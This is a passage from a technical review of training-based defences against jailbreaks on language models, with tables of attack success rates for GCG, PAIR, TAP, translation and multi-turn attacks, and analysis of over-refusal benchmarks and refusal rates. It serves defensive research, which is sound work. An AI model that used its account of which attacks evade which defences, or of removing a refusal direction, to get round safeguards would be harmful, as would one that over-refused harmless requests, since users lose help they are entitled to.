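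Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computation that protecting them took more overall. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an earlier version of the study by Howe, Zajac and colleagues, eight rounds on a model with 18 million weights made it more robust than four rounds on one with 45 million, and took slightly less computation.

The later version also asked who gains if attackers and defenders both spend more. On the spam task, the researchers calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep the ASR at 2%. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly

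attacker's computation ∝ (defender's computation)ᵏ

with k below 1. If k were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much on training would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. The attacker therefore has the advantage at every size they studied.

The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues. This extrapolates a long way from results on spam filters. However, their training used the slow search for suffixes, so a faster method such as LAT might improve the defender's position.

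Researchers have tested R2D2, CAT, ER-CAT and LPA only on chat models with at most about eight billion weights, so it is unclear whether these findings apply to the largest chatbots.

### Does resistance carry over to new attacks?

Developers can't train a model on attacks that nobody has invented yet, so adversarial training needs to also protect against attacks it didn't include.

Adversarial training works well against a new attack that is similar to the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on suffixes from GCG, the usual search method, and then tested them with BEAST, which builds more fluent suffixes one token at a time. Models of every size resisted both. Some evidence also suggests that the training suffixes needn't be as long as the attacker's. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work found in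 theory and in practice that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones, so doubling the training length should roughly quadruple the length that the model can resist.

But moving the attack string to a different place in the text can defeat the training. When Howe and colleagues inserted it nine tenths of the way through instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. The resistance the classifiers learned seems to depend partly on the attack's position.

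The training attack also needs to be strong. The 2024 version of the paper reported that models with more than 100 million weights could learn to resist optimised suffixes by training on random strings, while smaller models struggled. The later version found the opposite. Training on random strings helped the small models a little, reducing the ASR from above 95% to below 75%, but did little for the larger ones.

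R2D2, which trains a model on adversarial suffixes, lowered the success rate of every attack in HarmBench, but it was less effective against PAIR and TAP, which disguise harmful requests in fluent text. The researchers concluded that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack.

Training on embeddings seems to generalize better. In Fu and Wang's experiments on Qwen2.5, CAT reduced the attack success rate of DeepInception's nested stories from 58.5% to 0.2%, and PAIR's from 46% to 15%. Qwen is the most convincing case because it kept most of its usefulness, with a win rate of 77%. But the researchers didn't measure over-refusal separately, so the model may have partly learned to refuse stories in general.

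LPA is a more demanding test, since its training includes no harmful requests. Qwen3-8B had already gone through extensive safety training, which LPA might merely have strengthened. Merzouk and colleagues therefore also applied it to Mistral 7B, which refuses much less often:

| Prompts sent to Mistral 7B | ASR before LPA | ASR after LPA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 79% | 33% |
| Adversarial suffixes (GCG) | 78% | 3% |
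| Strings from an older search method (AutoPrompt) | 74% | 1% |
| Readable prompts from an evolutionary search (AutoDAN) | 81% | 1% |
| Prompts revised by an attacking model (PAIR) | 73% | 25% |
| Prompts revised along several branches (TAP) | 68% | 17% |

The protection extends to every attack after only eight training steps. However, harmful requests stated plainly now succeed more often than any of the attacks. This suggests that LPA taught Mistral to react to strange or elaborate prompts more than to recognise harm. The researchers didn't adjust the method for Mistral or train for longer, so better results may be possible.

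GCG and AutoPrompt had full access to the defended model, which makes their low figures more impressive. But none of the attacks was designed specifically against the personality training.

Another approach is to train the model on harmful requests disguised in fluent text. *MixAT* (2025) combines these reworded prompts with changes to embeddings, and its training takes about as long as CAT's.

In *Developing a Defence for Large Language Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Alekseevskaia, Khaibullin and Turdakov (2025) used paraphrasing as the only attack in training. A language model rewrites harmful questions in a scientific style, which makes some target models more likely to answer.

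The researchers collected 8,623 paraphrased questions with harmful replies and tested the questions on ten models. Seven were vulnerable, and the three Claude models were resistant. The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B to prefer safe replies over the harmful ones. The attack success rate fell from 70% to 39% with direct preference optimisation, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies, and to 24% with reinforcement learning, which uses a separate model to score replies.

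The researchers measured the ASR on the collection they had built for training and describe no separate test set, so these models may have learned to refuse only those particular questions. They also reported that average scores on 13 general tests rose from 31% to 40% and 38%. Learning to refuse is unlikely to have made the models so much more knowledgeable. The original model scored 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, which is about what it would get by guessing. It may have failed to give its answers in the expected format, a problem that the extra training happened to correct.

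## Can a model be trained to recognise harm however a request is worded?

Refusal training relies on examples, which can't include every way of asking for the same thing. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala, 2024) found that safety-trained models, including GPT-4, can answer harmful requests phrased in natural language that wasn't designed as a jailbreak. In a talk on this work, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli concluded that safety training generalises only partly.

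Paraphrasing a prompt is unlikely to help when a harmful request has been reworded naturally, because there is no disguise to remove. Several kinds of training therefore focus on something that changes less than the wording, such as the content of the harmful reply or the purpose of the request.

### Interrupting the harmful reply

Backtranslation relied on the fact that a useful reply has to contain the harmful content, however the attacker words the request. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used the same fact to train models without showing them any attacks. The method changes the activations a model produces while processing harmful text, so that it can't continue the text coherently.

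The training needs a set of harmful texts and a set of texts on which the model should stay the same. The second set consists of ordinary conversations and the over-refusal prompts in XSTest. Llama 3 refused most harmful requests, so it rarely produced the activations the researchers wanted to change. They therefore deleted the requests from the harmful set and kept only the replies. They also added examples of refusals to the second set so that Llama 3 would still refuse as usual.

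For a harmful text x, the loss is

L_harm = max(0, cos(A₀(x), A(x)))

A₀(x) is the original model's activations and A(x) is the activations of the model being trained. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the activations for a harmful reply were just two numbers, 3 and 4, changing them to 4 and −3 would reduce the loss from 1 to 0. The maximum stops the training from pushing the activations further once they are at right angles to the originals.

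For a harmless text z, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations:

L_keep = ‖A₀(z) − A(z)‖

The same change from (3, 4) to (4, −3) would cost about 7.1 here, so the training discourages it. At step t of T, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_harm + α(t/2T) × L_keep

where α is a constant. The training starts by concentrating entirely on harmful text and ends by giving both terms equal weight.

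Zou and colleagues compared their method with ordinary refusal training and, on Mistral, with R2D2, the adversarial training method that uses suffixes:

| Test | Mistral 7B, refusal training | Mistral 7B, R2D2 | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, refusal training | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
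| ASR, suffixes (GCG) | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| ASR, PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Average ASR, plain requests and nine attacks | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 was slightly better against the suffixes it was trained on, but circuit breakers were much better against PAIR, which neither method was trained on. Circuit breakers also barely affected MT-Bench scores. However, MT-Bench doesn't test over-refusal, and XSTest, which does, isn't an independent test here because the researchers used it in training.

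Later evaluations were less favourable. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* that circuit breakers on Mistral cut the attack success rate of role-play prompts from 72% to 5%. But the rate fell only from 55% to 43% for requests translated into Malayalam, and from 45% to 39% for requests with letters replaced by similar-looking characters. Perhaps the model's activations for a harmful reply depend on its language or spelling more than the method assumes. The model's arithmetic score also fell modestly in the same tests, from 49.5% to 45.8%.

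Long conversations are another weakness. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated attacks that gradually escalate a conversation succeeded 54.2% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original model. Circuit breakers did better in *D-Judge* (2026), where they reduced the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 from 45.6% to 17.0%. Adding a defence that rewords the model's replies, making it harder for an automated attacker to tell whether it is making progress, reduced the rate to 3.0%. The first study covered only ten harmful aims and let its attacker back up and try again up to ten times, which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

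Zou and colleagues had also claimed that their models resisted attacks on embeddings. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to such an attack and achieved an attack success rate of 100%. Schwinn acknowledges that this result might not carry over to realistic attacks, which have to use real text. The result matters most for models with public weights. It also suggests that the training made the harmful ability harder to reach but did not remove it.

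Training that changes activations can also ruin replies to harmless prompts without making the model refuse them. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes defences that achieved an attack success rate of 0% by altering a model's early layers, but made the model produce garbled text. Counting refusals would not detect this, so the study also measures how often harmless prompts receive incoherent replies.

### Teaching the model to ignore the disguise

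If a model refuses a plain request, the same refusal is the right response to a disguised version. Consistency training therefore uses the model's own response to the plain request as the example for training it on the disguised one.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways to do this. The simpler one is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had developed to stop models from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions. The model first answers a plain request c, usually with a refusal y. It then learns to give the same reply to a disguised version w by minimising

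L = −Σ log p(yₜ | w, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is token t of the reply. In the forgery example, the model would refuse the plain question about prescriptions, then train on that refusal as the answer to the version about a crime novel.

Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't tell the model what to write. Instead, it makes the model's activations for the disguised prompt resemble its original activations for the plain one:

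L = average of ‖A(w)[l, t] − A₀(c)[l, t]‖² over layers l and positions t

The two prompts have different lengths, and matching every position made training unstable. The researchers therefore matched only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

To build the training data, they disguised harmful requests from HarmBench in several ways and kept the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Their largest experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. ClearHarm and WildGuardTest contain harmful requests, while the last two columns show how many harmless prompts the model answered:

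| Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Replies from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which imitate the style of jailbreaks. The model may have learned to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, whether or not the underlying request is harmful.

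Irpan and colleagues reply that they deliberately left out the usual remedy, which is to train the model to answer harmless prompts that look harmful. Adding it would probably help. They also chose settings that weighted safety and helpfulness equally, and some other settings reduced over-refusal but let more attacks succeed. The two harmless test sets had only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

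Another argument for consistency training is that its examples come from the current model. If a developer changes its policy on what to refuse, the model's new refusals automatically become the training data. Examples from an older model might teach outdated rules or lower the quality of the new model's answers. Training on an older Gemini's replies stopped fewer attacks than BCT and gave slightly lower scores on the general knowledge test MMLU, but it preserved more helpfulness on WildJailbreak.

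### Consistency training for reasoning models

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. BCT trains them to reproduce all of this reasoning as well as the final refusal. ACT intervenes before the reasoning starts, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared the methods on five reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They matched activations only on the tokens, usually about six, that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so the method works even if the plain and disguised requests have no words in common. By this point the model has processed the whole prompt, so its activations can reflect what the user wants.

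The training set contained only about 100 harmful requests paired with disguised versions, plus 100 ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. PAIR or a similar process generated the disguises. The researchers then tested the models on different harmful requests, using both prepared prompts and an adaptive attacker, a language model they trained separately against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each request, and a single success counted as a failure of the defence.

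| Model | Static ASR: no defence | BCT | ACT | Adaptive ASR: no defence | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 0% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 51.0% | 2.4% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 97% | 15% | 0% |

ACT did at least as well as BCT against the adaptive attacker on every model, the opposite of what Irpan and colleagues had found with static attacks on models that don't reason. But one result suggests that the attacker could have been stronger. On Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, it succeeded on 36% of requests, while the prepared prompts, which a competent adaptive attacker would at least try, succeeded on 51%.

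ACT also reduced MMLU scores by about 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for BCT. MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal, however.

Shah and colleagues investigated why ACT worked better by replacing the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended models that concluded in favour of answering. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, but those trained with BCT often followed the bad reasoning and answered. ACT therefore seems to make the model lean towards refusal before it starts to reason, whereas BCT makes refusal depend more on the reasoning.

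On the two Qwen models, most of ACT's effect was a shift of the activations in a single direction. Adding this shift to the undefended models made them refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended models made them answer. The other three models showed this pattern only partly. This is a drawback for models with public weights, because anyone who finds the direction may be able to turn the defence off.

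### Does the model learn the meaning or memorise the examples?

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that BCT makes models memorise the surface features of their training examples. In their alternative, the model writes its own reply to the disguised prompt w at each step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request c, then scores every token:

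δₜ = log p(yₜ | w, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives a token, and p₀ is the probability that the copy gives it. A large δₜ means that the model gave this token a much higher probability than the copy would have given it in response to the plain request. Training reduces these differences. If the model begins to help the forger, for example, the copy gives that beginning a low probability, and training corrects the model at the point where it went wrong. BCT never makes this kind of correction, because it only shows the model finished refusals.

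The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them. Both methods reduced the ASR of static attacks from above 30% to below 5%. Against an adaptive attacker, the new method kept the ASR at about 1% or lower. For BCT, the paper's abstract implies an average of 13%, but its results section gives 5%. The difference on Qwen3-8B was small, with an ASR of 1% for the new method and 4% for BCT, although Shah and colleagues had found that a similar attacker succeeded 30% of the time against the same model trained with BCT. BCT's robustness evidently depends heavily on how researchers set up the training and the attack.

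The methods differed more in how useful they left the model. BCT reduced GPT-OSS-20B to single-digit scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while the new method preserved much of its ability. BCT probably doesn't have to cause this collapse, because Shah and colleagues also trained their version of GPT-OSS-20B on ordinary instructions, and it still scored 81% on MMLU. The new method needs more computation than BCT because the model has to write new replies throughout training.

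A more basic objection is that a model can behave consistently and still behave badly. If it answers a plainly worded harmful request, consistency training may teach it to answer disguised versions too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by including only requests that the model had refused. But the training may have wider side effects. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* reports tests of seven consistency methods on 108 models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced some problems, such as exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, but made the models more likely to flatter users or agree with their mistakes. Irpan and colleagues found less of this behaviour after training specifically against it, so the effect seems to depend on what the model learns to be consistent about.

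Researchers are still exploring which parts of a model to train. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* applies the same idea to other components of the network and reports that this is competitive with earlier methods at defending against jailbreaks.

### Why not just paraphrase the prompt?

Consistency training and intent-revealing rewrites both aim to give a disguised request the response that its plain version would get. A rewriter has to recover the plain request from text it has never seen, and it may fail. In consistency training, developers start with the plain request and add the disguise themselves, so they always know what the disguised version is asking for.

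One experiment by Irpan and colleagues comes close to combining the two. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then resisted the wrong answer in 86% of cases, up from 49%. This worked without training, but only because the researchers already had a clean version of each question. They considered it impractical to recover a clean version of every harmful prompt, and designed ACT to build the same effect into the model's weights.

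After consistency training, the model still reads the user's own words, so long or precise prompts don't lose detail through paraphrasing. But the model may learn to ignore too much. A novelist's explanation of why she is asking about forgery could be a disguise for a harmful request or useful context. Developers can tell an intent-revealing rewriter to keep relevant context and can check what it removed, but they can't easily check what a trained model ignores.

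A model given consistency training can also miss disguises that differ greatly from those in its training data. A paraphraser might still disrupt such a disguise by accident, especially if it depends on exact characters, so the two methods could work well together.

### Reasoning about safety before answering

The intention analysis described earlier asks a model to identify what the user really wants before it answers. A model can also be trained to do this routinely. In Safety Chain-of-Thought (SCoT), Yang, Shi and colleagues' version of this training, the model first summarises the request, then states whether it falls into any of eight harmful categories, such as violence or invasion of privacy, and finally answers or refuses.

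They began with 4,994 harmful requests from the circuit-breaker data. GPT-4o-mini reworded these in slang and unusual dialects or surrounded them with persuasive context, such as role play or appeals to experts. It also wrote the summaries and identified the categories. For harmless requests, the researchers used questions from a public collection called Dolly and paired each summary with the target model's own answer. The loss is

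L = −Σ log p(harmful examples) − λ × Σ log p(harmless examples)

where p is the probability of each token in the desired reply, including the safety reasoning. They set λ to 1, which gave both kinds of example the same weight. Training took about three hours on two processors.

The researchers tested 26 attacks. Some of their results for Mistral 7B are below, including a version trained without the safety reasoning and one that received written instructions to reason about safety but no training:

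| Attack | No defence | Instructions only | Trained without reasoning | SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 72% | 8% | 1% | 2% |
| Translation into Malayalam | 55% | 6% | 11% | 0% |
| Instructions not to refuse | 76% | 5% | 9% | 0% |
| Suffixes (GCG) | 89% | – | 88% | 38% |
| PAIR | 70% | – | 8% | 0% |

Even simple instructions helped a lot, and against most attacks the training worked well without either the reasoning or the reworded requests. When the researchers kept the reasoning but left out the rewordings, Mistral's ASR was 50% for suffixes and at most 8% for every other attack. The reasoning mattered most for suffixes and some translations. On Llama 3.1, the ASR for Malayalam requests was 38% without a defence, 25% after training without reasoning and 3% with SCoT. Translations test generalisation better than role play, slang or dialect do, because the training included rewordings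 in those styles but no translations.

SCoT reduced Mistral's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 49.5% to 47.0% and its MMLU score from 56.3% to 53.6%. Llama 3.1's mathematics score hardly changed, but the size of its MMLU loss is uncertain because the paper gives it as 2.5 points in one place and 7 in another.

These tests don't measure over-refusal. When the researchers trained Mistral without harmless examples, its attack success rate was almost zero for every attack, but it also scored zero on mathematics and general knowledge because it had learned to refuse everything. The full version doesn't refuse everything, but it could still refuse a pharmacist's question about forged prescriptions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SCoT makes replies slightly slower, even to harmless requests, and that its fixed categories may not cover new kinds of harm.

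OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) applies a similar idea to models that already reason at length, such as o1. It teaches the model to reason explicitly through written safety specifications before answering. This could help with unfamiliar wording, because the model can compare the request with a rule instead of relying on its resemblance to earlier examples. It could also help the model distinguish a novelist who wants a believable scene from a forger who wants instructions, since the rule can include the reason an answer is dangerous.

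Xu and colleagues found a much lower attack success rate for o1-mini than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is consistent with reasoning helping, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much the safety reasoning contributed.

The main objection is that reasoning can lead a model to the wrong conclusion. Shah and colleagues cite studies in which models correctly identified a request as harmful, then gradually reasoned their way to answering it. Some attacks interfere with the reasoning or make it so long that the model becomes less likely to refuse. Shah and colleagues take this as strong evidence that more deliberation isn't making models as safe as expected.

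Their experiment with replaced reasoning suggests that a model can be inclined to refuse before it starts to reason, as it seems to be after ACT, and still use its reasoning to decide difficult cases. Shah and colleagues propose combining ACT with training on outputs but haven't tested whether the two would help or interfere with each other. The model would also still have to write extra reasoning for every request, including the great majority that are harmless.

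### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

All these methods still depend heavily on a choice between answering and refusing. OpenAI's safe-completions training (2025) instead rewards the model for answers that are safe and useful. The model doesn't have to decide whether the person asking about prescriptions is a novelist or a forger, as long as its answer would be safe to give to either.

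A simple reward of this kind multiplies a safety score s by a helpfulness score h:

R = s × h

Suppose safety and helpfulness are each scored from 0 to 1. Complete instructions for forging a prescription might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. An answer that describes the forger's nervousness at the counter and explains in general terms how pharmacists catch forgeries might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.6. Training would favour this last answer because its reward is the highest.

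This should make the wording of a request matter less, because the safety score depends on what the reply contains. It could also limit the damage when a disguise works, because a model that has learned to leave out dangerous details might still omit them after accepting the cover story. A model that has learned only to answer or refuse may give complete instructions at that point.

But an attacker could ask a series of narrow questions and combine the partial answers into something that no single answer contained. Scoring whole conversations could reduce this problem, though not if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts. A refusal gives away less and may be better when even general information would be dangerous. The reward can encourage refusals in these cases by giving such information a low safety score, but only if the judge that sets the score can recognise the danger.

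Safe partial answers also make the ASR harder to measure, because a search for refusal phrases would count the answer about pharmacists as a successful attack.

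## What do these defences cost in usefulness, delay and money?

A defence can make a model's answers worse, lead it to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), slow it down or make it more expensive to run. Researchers usually check the quality of answers with tests of general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. These tests contain few sensitive questions, so over-refusal has to be tested separately. With latent adversarial training, for example, the usual tests missed a large rise in over-refusal.

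### How over-refusal benchmarks work

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones. There are 25 of each of ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions of crimes and private details about fictional characters. The researchers also made small edits to produce 200 unsafe questions, for example by changing killing a computer process to killing a person. The unsafe questions help identify models that do well on the safe ones only because they answer everything.

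The researchers read every reply and classified it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if the answer is wrong. A reply that only suggests doing something else counts as a full refusal. Partial refusals include replies that object to "killing time" at an airport and then explain how to do it.

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 22%. It often refused a question even when its reply correctly identified the subject as a video game. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were too sensitive to particular words.

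In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process and produced 80,000 prompts. They count a refusal as wrong if the model could have given a safe and plausible answer, for example to a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests in ten categories and turned each into five prompts that were meant to be harmless but likely to be refused. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe. If they voted that a prompt was unsafe, a model without safety training answered it, and the researchers kept the prompt if the three models judged the answer safe.

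In a comparison with experts, the voting models passed 96% of safe prompts and 16% of harmful ones. If 100 of every 1,000 generated prompts are harmful, the models would pass 864 safe prompts and 16 harmful ones, so about 1.8% of the collection would be harmful prompts that should be refused.

The researchers also made a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. This subset probably has a higher share of harmful prompts, because models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful.

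### What the newest models refuse

XSTest no longer separates the leading models because it has become too easy. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts. But XSTest can still reveal the damage a defence does, as it did with paraphrasing.

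These figures cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves. Jordan separately recorded requests that a provider's filter blocked, and only Opus 5 had many of them. The user gets no answer in either case, but retraining the model wouldn't remove the filter's false alarms.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. A classifier trained to detect harmful text is unsuitable because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a refusal is safe text. Searching for refusal phrases worked fairly well in 2024, when Cui and colleagues found that its results were within about 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's for the two models they checked. It works less well now. Across all of Jordan's prompts, a phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33%, but two judge models both labelled only 21% of its responses as refusals, because it often begins with a refusal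 phrase and then answers. Opus 5 refuses more conversationally, so the search found a rate of 7% when the judges found 11.5%.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the subject and wording of the prompts. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time on 12 benign biology research prompts, each tried five times. But in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of 1,490 tasks about laboratory procedures, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7%. The models and prompts both differ, so these results don't establish that Opus 5 is less cautious than Opus 4.7. Changing only the framing of the prompts in *RefusalBench* raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 87%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that blocks imposed before the model could reply stopped nearly all of a test on diagnosing rare diseases.

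### Safer models tend to refuse more

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on the hard subset and on 600 harmful prompts. Models that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

GPT-3.5 Turbo illustrates the trade-off. Between the first and last versions tested, its refusal rate on the hard harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%. But it also answered more of the harmful prompts, and the last version refused only 62%.

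The trade-off isn't fixed, though. The GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo, but refused considerably more of the harmful ones. A defence can therefore improve safety by merely making the model more cautious, or by helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Reporting the ASR and the over-refusal rate together shows which has happened.

### From a benchmark to real traffic

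Even a low rate of wrong refusals can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A defence stops 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others:

harmful requests stopped = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

harmless requests blocked = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Only 9% of the requests the defence blocks are harmful. Blocking 99% of harmful requests instead of 95% would stop another 40. Halving the rate at which it blocks harmless requests would let 4,995 more of them through.

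A defence that blocks some honest users may still be worthwhile if it prevents serious harm. A novelist whose question is blocked loses some time, while a single answer about a dangerous weapon could do enormous harm. For less serious misuse, blocking ten honest users to stop one dishonest one is harder to justify.

A rate from OR-Bench's hard subset would be a poor replacement for the 1% in this example, because the subset consists of prompts chosen because models refused them. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full collection but 99.8% of the hard subset. Even the full collection consists of prompts designed to cause refusals, and Cui and colleagues note that prompts sampled at random from ordinary collections cause very few refusals.

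Suppose a model refuses 20% of prompts like those in the hard subset, which make up 0.5% of a service's traffic, and 0.01% of other harmless requests. Its overall rate of wrong refusals is

0.20 × 0.005 + 0.0001 × 0.995 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%, far below 20%. But if the service is for pharmacists, and half of their questions resemble the hard prompts, the same model will wrongly refuse about 10% of requests. Developers therefore need to know what their own users ask before they can estimate the cost of a defence. Benchmarks are more useful for comparing two defences on the same prompts.

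### Paying once or paying every time

Developers pay for training once for each model they release. Some of the methods described earlier take only minutes or hours on small models, but the full cost also includes collecting data and testing the result.

A paraphraser costs little to set up but adds to the cost of every request. If training and testing cost $20,000 and each paraphrase costs a tenth of a cent, the paraphraser becomes more expensive after 20 million requests. For a small company that rents its model, paraphrasing may still be the only choice.

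If training against jailbreaks makes a model worse at mathematics, every user gets the worse model, including the great majority who would never try a jailbreak. But a developer can limit the loss of usefulness from paraphrasing by rewriting only suspicious prompts.

The table compares the main methods when they run on every request. "Weights" means that the defender needs access to the target model's weights.

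| Method | Extra model calls | Delay | Weights | Usual loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | None | Yes | Over-refusal, sometimes much worse answers |
| Circuit breakers | None | Almost none | Yes | Slightly worse mathematics |
| Consistency training | None | None | Yes | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
| Training to reason about safety | None, but longer replies | Small | Yes | Slightly lower scores on general tests |
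| Self-reminder | None, but a longer prompt | Small | No | Over-refusal |
| Paraphrasing | 1 | Before the reply starts | No | Lost details and garbled requests |
| SmoothLLM | 1 for each copy after the first | Until every copy has a reply | No | Mistakes caused by damaged text |
| Backtranslation | 2 | After the reply is complete | No | Refusal of requests that nobody made |
| SAID | 2 or more | Before the reply starts | No | Small in its developers' tests |
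| SRD-Guard | 24 for scoring, plus the rewriting | Before the reply starts | No | Lost context, slight over-refusal |
| Harm-removing rewrite | 1 | Before the reply starts | No | An answer to a different request |

The delay depends on whether the calls can run at the same time, as well as on how many there are. SmoothLLM can process all its copies at once, which costs as much as processing them in turn but takes much less time. Backtranslation has to make its calls one after another and can't start until the reply is complete. A chatbot normally displays its reply as it writes, so users would notice this delay more than the same number of seconds added to a background task.

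Backtranslation's check for bad guesses also needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to its words, and a company that rents the model may not be able to see them.

### Five defences against 13 attacks

Most of these costs come from separate studies with different models and tests. Xu and colleagues compared five defences under the same conditions in their evaluation framework, Security Cube. They used 13 attacks, 200 harmful requests and two target models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Besides circuit breakers, they tested:

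- a self-reminder, which is an instruction in the system prompt to behave safely
- Llama Guard, a trained filter
- Hidden State Guard, a filter that looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity
- Aligner, a second model that rewrites the reply after the target model has finished it

They measured each defence by how much it reduced the ASR:

defence success = (ASR without defence − ASR with defence) / ASR without defence

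A reduction from 40% to 10% therefore gets the same score, 75%, as a reduction from 4% to 1%. The first two columns of figures below show the average of this score over the 13 attacks, weighted equally.

| Defence | Success, Mistral | Success, Llama 3 | Extra tokens | Extra delay | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0.2 s | 0 |
| Self-reminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | 1.4 s | 0 |
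| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 3.2 s | 5.9 GB |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 0.8 s | 15.3 GB |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 29.7 s | 5.9 GB |

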